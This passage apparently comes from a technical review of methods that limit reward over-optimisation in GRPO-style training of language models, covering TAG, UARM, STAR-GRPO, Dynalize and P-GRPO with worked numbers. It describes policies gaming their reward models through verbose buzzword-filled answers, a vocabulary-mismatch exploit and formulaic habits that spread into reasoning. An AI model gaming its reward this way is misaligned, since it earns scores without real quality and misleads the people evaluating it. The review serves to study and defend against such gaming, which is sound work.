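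TAG can also choose the anchor automatically. It trains a copy of the policy on each reward alone for 300 steps and picks the reward that moved the policy least, measured by KL divergence per token. The method chose correctness in every test because the other rewards moved the policy between 2.8 and 23 times as far. The rule relies on easily exploited rewards changing the policy a lot. A useless reward that the policy already satisfies would cause no change, so the rule would select it. In preference-based training, the natural anchor is also a learned reward, and gating a bonus on it does not correct its errors.

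### One inflated score moves the baseline

In the earlier group of eight, a spurious score of 6.0 pulled the mean above every other response's score. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. A policy asked for a brief, practical tip writes four responses. A concise, useful one scores 8, and a long one full of buzzwords and bold text scores 20. The group's mean is 9, so the useful response gets an advantage of −0.15 and the long one gets 1.66. In the logs, this problem typically appears as a group with one very large advantage and slightly negative advantages for almost all the other responses. Ranking the responses limits the damage but still puts the inflated one first.

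The UARM method lowers the influence of scores that the reward model is unsure about. The reward model learns from numerical ratings and predicts a range for each response's rating. UARM uses held-out data to set the width of these ranges so that about 90% of the ratings fall inside them.

1. Convert the width of each response's range into a noise variance, $\sigma_i^2$.
2. Subtract the group's average noise variance from the variance of its scores. What remains, $s^2$, is the estimated variance of true quality.
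3. Compute the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

If every response is equally uncertain, this is the ordinary advantage multiplied by $s$ and divided by the standard deviation of the scores, so UARM also shrinks updates from near-tied groups. With an accurate noise estimate, it would roughly halve the advantages in the group scored from 0.80 to 0.87.

It doesn't correct the baseline, however, because $\bar r$ is still the unweighted mean. Suppose the long response in the example has a noise variance of 160 and the other three have almost none, so $s^2$ is about 4. The long response's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.13, as intended. But the useful response's undeserved penalty more than triples, from −0.15 to about −0.5, because $s$ is now smaller.

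The noise estimate has problems too. For a normal distribution, a range containing 90% of ratings is 3.29 standard deviations wide, but the formula divides the width by 1.645, so the estimate is twice as large as it should be. A range can also be wide because raters disagree. The calibration holds only for responses like those in the held-out data, but training moves the policy towards unfamiliar ones.

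The experiments tested only how well the reward model predicts ratings. On the half of the test responses that UARM was most certain about, its predictions explained 54% of the variation in ratings on HelpSteer, 79% on UltraFeedback and 98.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best alternative methods reached 53%, 77% and 95.5%, and a random half gave 36%, 56% and 85%. UARM's uncertainty estimates therefore identify responses whose ratings are easier to predict. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of policy training to future work, so it is unknown whether UARM reduces over-optimisation.

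Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-GRPO*, deal with the baseline directly. Their method scores every response twice, once with the training reward and once with a second scorer, called the anchor. (Here the anchor is a check on the score, unlike in TAG.) A response is less reliable the further its training reward exceeds the anchor's score. In their medical experiment, the reliability was

$$w = \exp\!\big(-2\max(0,\; D/0.1 - 1.645)\big)$$

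where $D$ is the training reward minus the anchor's score. A gap of 0.15 leaves the reliability at 1. A gap of 0.2 reduces it to 0.49, and a gap of 0.3 to 0.07.

STAR uses these weights to estimate the group's centre, with a method that limits the effect of outliers. It then multiplies each advantage by the response's reliability and reduces it further if the whole group is unreliable. The timing of the first step matters a great deal. Suppose seven responses score 0 and an eighth has a high score with a reliability of 0.1:

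| Method | Advantage of the unreliable response | Advantage of each other response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| GRPO, then multiply by reliability | 0.26 | −0.38 |
| Reliability-weighted mean and standard deviation | 0.84 | −0.12 |
| STAR | At most 0.10 | At most 0.014 in size |

Multiplying the advantages by reliability after computing them leaves the other seven responses with the full penalty. Their advantages no longer balance the outlier's, so the update lowers the probability of almost everything the policy wrote. If a weighted mean and standard deviation are used instead, giving the outlier less weight also reduces the standard deviation, which restores much of the outlier's advantage.

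In the medical experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned from scores that GPT-4o-mini assigned using a list of criteria. The anchor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, judged responses without the criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in training, evaluated the results.

| Measure | GRPO | STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge's score | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Independent judge's score | 0.271 | 0.317 |
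| Criteria credited only by the training judge | 24.6% | 22.0% |

A remedy for over-optimisation should produce a lower proxy reward and a higher independent score. But STAR had information from a second judge that GRPO lacked, and training GRPO on the average or the lower of the two scores would have been a fairer baseline. STAR's advantages also never exceed 1 in absolute value, while GRPO's can reach 3.9 in the groups of 16 used here. Part of the difference could therefore come from STAR's weaker optimisation, if GRPO had already passed its peak.

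A second experiment provides less evidence about the weights. A policy trained with ordinary GRPO learned to exploit a mismatch between its vocabulary and the reward model's, so the reward model scored different text from what the policy had written. STAR avoided this, but it trained on the score of the correctly decoded text, and average reliability stayed above 0.98. Its success was therefore probably due mostly to using the correct text.

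### Shared bias survives comparison

A judge that consistently favours length ranks the longest of eight equally good answers first, no matter how many pairs it compares. A strong bias also makes the judge's verdicts more consistent, so the results of the noise checks will look reassuring.

The developer therefore has to log what kinds of responses are winning. *ConRub-Med* records that the longer response won 60 of 120 accepted comparisons. The standard error is 4.6 percentage points, so this result rules out a strong preference for length but not a mild one. Logging can reveal only biases that someone has thought to measure.

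Dynalize, the method Baldo and colleagues propose, searches for unexpected biases during training. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses with their scores and the signs of their advantages. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and can add one penalty to a list if the habit appears in at least two groups. A smaller model then checks every new response against the list, and each penalty that applies subtracts 0.5 from the reward. A penalty stays on the list until none of the sampled responses trigger it.

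They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, and measured quality with a separate benchmark for each:

| Training | Counselling: peak | Counselling: final | Stories: peak | Stories: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Reward model with Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The baseline's performance clearly peaked and then declined on both tasks. Dynalize also reached a higher peak, which slower training alone wouldn't explain. However, it used two additional models, and the comparison includes no baseline in which those models simply graded the responses. About half of the overall gain in counselling at the end of training came from one of five categories. That category covers repetitive and formulaic language, which closely matches what the penalties target.

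Some habits were harmless in a single response. In counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60% without penalties. With Dynalize, it grew just as fast until a penalty for it was added to the list. Habits also spread to the model's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. When the model was trained on stories without penalties, the share of its reasoning that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

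Training has to penalise a habit before it becomes universal. If every response in a group begins with "Okay", they all receive the same penalty, and subtracting the group's mean reward cancels it. When 60% of responses have the habit, almost every group of 16 contains one without it, but at 99% only about 15% of groups do, so the policy has few better examples to learn from.

Retraining the reward model, the obvious alternative, did not prevent over-optimisation. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs that targeted the discovered habits to an original set of about 30,000. The new reward model was about as accurate as the original (78.6% against 78.5%), and training against it still raised the reward while quality eventually fell, mostly because the policy found different habits to exploit. Dynalize can respond to new habits as they appear, but it can't find a bias that the model reading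 the responses shares or doesn't notice.

### Majority preferences

Group normalisation can also erase the difference between a majority preference and a unanimous one. Suppose 70% of users prefer short answers and 30% prefer detailed ones. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to all their choices scores short answers 0.85 points higher. In a group with four answers of each kind, standardising gives short answers an advantage of 1 and detailed ones −1, just as it would if everyone preferred short answers. As with cyclic preferences, a single ranking can't represent what these users want. An average win rate can hide the problem, so the developer should log results separately for each kind of user.

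Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, give the policy information about the user and divide users into clusters. Their method, P-GRPO, replaces the group's mean and standard deviation with those of all past rewards for the user's cluster, $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$. If $A_i$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage and $\bar r$ and $s_r$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, the new advantage is

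$$\frac{s_r}{\sigma_p}A_i + \frac{\bar r - \mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

The first term shrinks the updates from near-tied groups. The second raises or lowers the advantage of every response in the group, depending on whether the group did better than usual for that cluster. As a result, if a reward model adds an arbitrary constant to all the scores for one prompt, P-GRPO treats it as a difference in quality, which ordinary GRPO does not. The experiments mostly avoided this problem by basing rewards on correct answers or similarity to reference texts.

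The paper's argument that GRPO suppresses minorities is weaker than its results. In its example, users' responses either pass or fail, and the average size of GRPO's advantages is 0.6 when the pass rate is 10% or 90%, but 1.0 when it is 50%. The size depends on how easily users are satisfied, not on how many of them there are. If the pass rate is the same for every prompt in a cluster, P-GRPO also produces average sizes of 0.6 and 1.0, so it doesn't correct the difference in this example.

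In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model predicted which film a user would watch next:

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst clusters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| GRPO, normalised by cluster within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational Preference Learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

P-GRPO matched the accuracy of Variational Preference Learning, which infers each user's preferences as hidden variables, and had a much smaller gap between clusters. The gap was only slightly smaller than with GRPO. Assigning users to clusters at random removed the gain, which suggests that the clusters carried useful information about preferences. The clusters came from age, gender and occupation, so a developer whose logs lack this information would need another way to tell users apart.

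### Combining uncertainty with comparison

Group-wise comparison deals with arbitrary scales and extreme scores, but it doesn't show whether the highest-scoring response deserved its rank. An uncertainty estimate helps with this because it can flag a response unlike any in the preference data, though it doesn't correct an arbitrary scale. The two methods therefore complement each other, but the result depends on how a developer combines them.

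If the developer subtracts an uncertainty penalty before ranking, a small change in the penalty can move a response from first to last. In the group of eight with scores from 1.0 to 1.6 and a spurious 6.0, a penalty of 4.3 points on the spurious response changes nothing, because it still comes first. A penalty of 5.1 points puts it last, and the update then lowers its probability as much as possible, even if it was merely unfamiliar. Reliability weights avoid this jump. If the spurious response has a reliability close to zero, the developer can leave it out and rank the other seven. The response that scored 1.6 then gets the highest advantage, and the unfamiliar one gets none. But if the developer leaves out every unfamiliar response, the policy can't learn from a new kind of answer that is better. Sending such responses to a stronger judge would be safer than ignoring them.

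None of the five corrections tests ranking together with an uncertainty estimate, so the benefit of combining them is still a prediction. A theorem in *STAR-GRPO* already shows the main limit of the combination. If an error raises both scores of a response by the same amount, no test based on the difference between the scores can detect it better than guessing. For example, if two judges share a bias towards length, they give a long answer the same undeserved bonus, so their scores agree and the longest answer wins the comparison. Uncertainty estimates also tend to miss this bonus. Only judgements without that bias, such as human ratings collected to control for length, can reveal the mistake.
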